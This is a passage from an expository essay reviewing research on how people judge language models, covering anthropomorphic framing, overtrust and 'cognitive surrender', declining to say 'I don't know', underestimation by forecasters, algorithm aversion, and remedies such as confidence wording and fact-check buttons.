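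The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15. Hardly anyone thought language models had bodily feelings, whichever video they saw. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings below those of people who watched nothing. Emotional ratings had little room to fall, but cognitive ratings could have fallen a long way. The companion video had the same effect on a new sample nine months later.

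The companion video did not make people trust language models more; average trust was 4.31 out of 7 after that video and 4.77 after the tool video. In the later study, 604 people also answered factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall. Calling a chatbot a companion therefore had a much larger effect on what people believed about it than on how they used its answers.

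Critics of AI journalism often blame words like "thinks" and "learns" for misleading readers. In a 2026 preprint, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this by rewriting published articles in two versions. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about recommendation systems, such as Netflix's, instead of language models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

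The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of a plausible size. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the only sign of an effect was weak evidence of a change in how people compared AI with human teachers.

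Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing. A single reading session can therefore change opinions, so wording had almost no effect not just because people ignored the texts. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading. Most of their participants had presumably also seen many articles about machines that "think", so reading one more or one fewer may have changed their views little.

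The two experiments do not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues varied what the videos claimed about language models and asked about mental capacities, while Hou's team varied the wording of the same claims and asked mostly about policy and work. Neither provides much evidence that replacing "the model learned" with "developers trained the model" will by itself change what readers believe. Writers still have a good reason to make that change, because the second phrase makes clear who did the work.

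### Judging ability from a few answers

No one can try a chatbot on every task, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on other tasks. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2024. They showed people whether a system had answered one question correctly and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and trained software that could predict them, so people evidently generalise in fairly regular ways. Someone who sees a correct answer in college physics, for example, may reasonably expect correct arithmetic too, because a person who can do the physics can almost always add.

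The researchers then used these predictions to estimate which questions people would give to different models and how well each model would answer them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose for them.

Suppose a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people use it for only 30 questions out of 100, and it gets 95% of them right. That is 28.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones. A stronger model impresses people, so they use it for 90 questions, and it gets 90% right, or 81 right and 9 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model has a net benefit of 72 and the weak one 27. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the weak model has a net benefit of 13.5 and the stronger one a net loss of 9.

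The stronger model is still better at answering questions. The loss occurs because users don't know where it fails. A later model that failed less often, or failed where people expect it to, would not have the problem. The finding is therefore a reason to make a model's weaknesses easier to predict, as well as rarer.

This is also some of the closest evidence, though indirect, on how people react to staged demonstrations. Participants saw individual answers and drew conclusions about others, as an audience does, but nobody had picked the answers to sell them something. Most other experiments on trust in chatbots use conversations, descriptions or single pieces of advice. Research on advertising suggests that audiences may overlook this kind of selection. Investment companies tend to advertise their best-performing funds, and Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer reported in 2009 that investors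 responded to the advertised results as if nobody had selected them. A direct test would show one group a company's chosen examples and another group a random sample from the same model, then compare both groups' predictions with the model's success rate.

### Believing a particular answer

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues examined how well people can judge a language model's individual answers. They gave people questions that most would find hard, along with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the probability it assigned to its answer.

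People can misjudge a model's answers in two ways. If a model is right 60% of the time and users expect 80%, they are overconfident by 20 points. They may also fail to tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by giving every answer an 80% chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues found both problems when people read the explanations that models normally write. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and they distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the model's internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell which answers were right.

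Users do notice some contradictions. In the experiment with Theta, half of the chatbot's answers contradicted themselves. One said that scuba diving was possible at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities had banned it completely. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers but only 62% of the contradictory ones. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference, because the questions were deliberately obscure. Participants agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. Checking for contradictions is sensible but will miss most well-written false answers.

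A conversational style can also make false information more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 people ask a question of what they thought was a new health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the more conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because it weakened the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. The experiment measured credibility after one exchange, so it did not test whether anyone would act on the advice.

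In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people do with a chatbot's wrong answers. They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting but incorrect answers. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

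Participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, when the chatbot was right, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Across the three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's Ars Technica report *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

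Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. But the same figures suggest that using the chatbot can be a good bet. If it is right with probability q, and people go on using it in the same way, the average change in accuracy is

25q − 15(1 − q)

which is positive whenever q is above 0.375. A person who follows a chatbot that is usually right will do better on average than one who ignores it, and will also adopt most of its mistakes. The problem is the failure to tell the two kinds of answer apart, especially when a mistake would be serious.

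### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people to test whether access to a chatbot changes how often people decline to answer when they don't know. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

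In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. The table shows the average share of the six questions that people declined or answered correctly.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
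|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | Not scored | Not scored |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | Not scored | Not scored |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Each row compares different people, so the figures don't show how any one person changed. The difference is still very large, and it recurs in every experiment. In experiment 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of questions, while people with access to it declined 3%. People with access to AI also gave fewer correct answers, so its advice must have led some of them to abandon an answer they knew or could have guessed. In experiment 2, where nothing was at stake, the average confidence of people with AI was 75.9 out of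 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only for people who were more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, people without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. The risk of losing money reduced the average number of questions on which participants asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5.

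Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong, but participants didn't know it was wrong. In most people's experience, chatbots answer simple factual questions correctly, so they could reasonably expect one to know the colour of a football shirt. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Trusting a better model in the same way would probably have raised people's scores. The experiments show that an available answer can make people stop declining to answer, but not how often this does harm in ordinary use. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM interviewed Capraro about it.

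### Underestimating language models

People also make the opposite mistake, and experts have often made it. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress from skilled forecasters. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. They expected about 12.7% by June 2022, but a Google model called Minerva reached 50.3%. Progress on the exam questions in MMLU was also much faster than they predicted, but it was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering.

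A larger forecasting tournament in 2022 asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters with strong records gave an average probability of 2.3% that this would happen by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. One such miss doesn't make a forecast unreasonable, but several in the same direction suggest that forecasters gave too little weight to rapid improvement.

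Experts have overestimated AI too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, partly because the job involves much more than classifying images.

Some people underestimate models because developers train them to predict the next word. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun thought that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Within about two years, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He may still be right that text is a poor way to learn physics, but he was wrong about what a model trained on text could answer.

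Othello-GPT illustrates that a simple training objective is a poor guide to what a network will develop. Finding out whether a model can do a task requires testing it on that task. Testing is just as necessary when enthusiasts infer from the size of the corpus that a model must know everything in it.

A visible mistake can also put people off a useful system. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people chose whether to base their bonus on their own predictions or a statistical model's, for outcomes such as students' success in a business course. Those who had watched the model work, errors included, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. The researchers called this **algorithm aversion**. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people who had not watched an algorithm make mistakes often gave its advice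 more weight than the same advice from a person. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word might therefore lose a user it would have helped with a contract.

Knowing that a machine wrote something can lower people's opinion of it. In a study published in 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and then showed them replies. Replies from AI made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from AI. A reader may have good reasons to value a message less if no person took the trouble to write it, even if the message is well written and accurate about the situation.

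Professionals can also fail to benefit from a capable model. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had prepared, scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have GPT-4. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions, and others may not have known how to ask for them. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better doctor.

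### What corrects beliefs

Lowering people's trust is an improvement only if they trusted too much. A good remedy makes people trust right answers more than wrong ones, and an experiment that includes only wrong answers can't test for this.

Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right became more accurate on average, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method depends on how well the model's internal probabilities match its accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after post-training, so developers may have to correct the probabilities first.

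Buttons for checking facts may also make people less trusting of a chatbot's false answers. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some people saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the information, some had to click it before continuing, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice did so, according to McVerry. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, which could partly explain their lower trust. The chatbot gave only false information, so the experiment couldn't show whether checking a true answer increases trust in it.

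Written warnings have had mixed results. In an online experiment with 419 people, a warning about false statements made false text seem less accurate to people without significantly changing their view of true text. In another with 508 people, a notice about a chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how much people trusted its information about sunscreen. A general notice about training data may have little effect because it gives readers no reason to doubt a particular claim.

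Rewards and feedback also make people more careful. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of faulty AI advice in ordinary conditions. When they earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been correct, they rejected 42%, but still accepted most of it. Because the experiment introduced payment and feedback together, it can't show how much each contributed.

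Explaining how language models work may make people slightly more careful with contradictory answers. The machine video did not reduce people's overall reliance on Theta, but those who watched it agreed with 57% of its contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. They accepted its consistent answers about as often as everyone else, so the small improvement was limited to answers they had reason to doubt.

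Experience can correct people's beliefs if they find out how well they did. People who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.41 after working through questions with Theta, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet worked through them. But people who don't measure their results can keep a false impression. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools from early that year and some without. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools, yet afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but nobody would have noticed the programmers' mistake if their work had not been timed.
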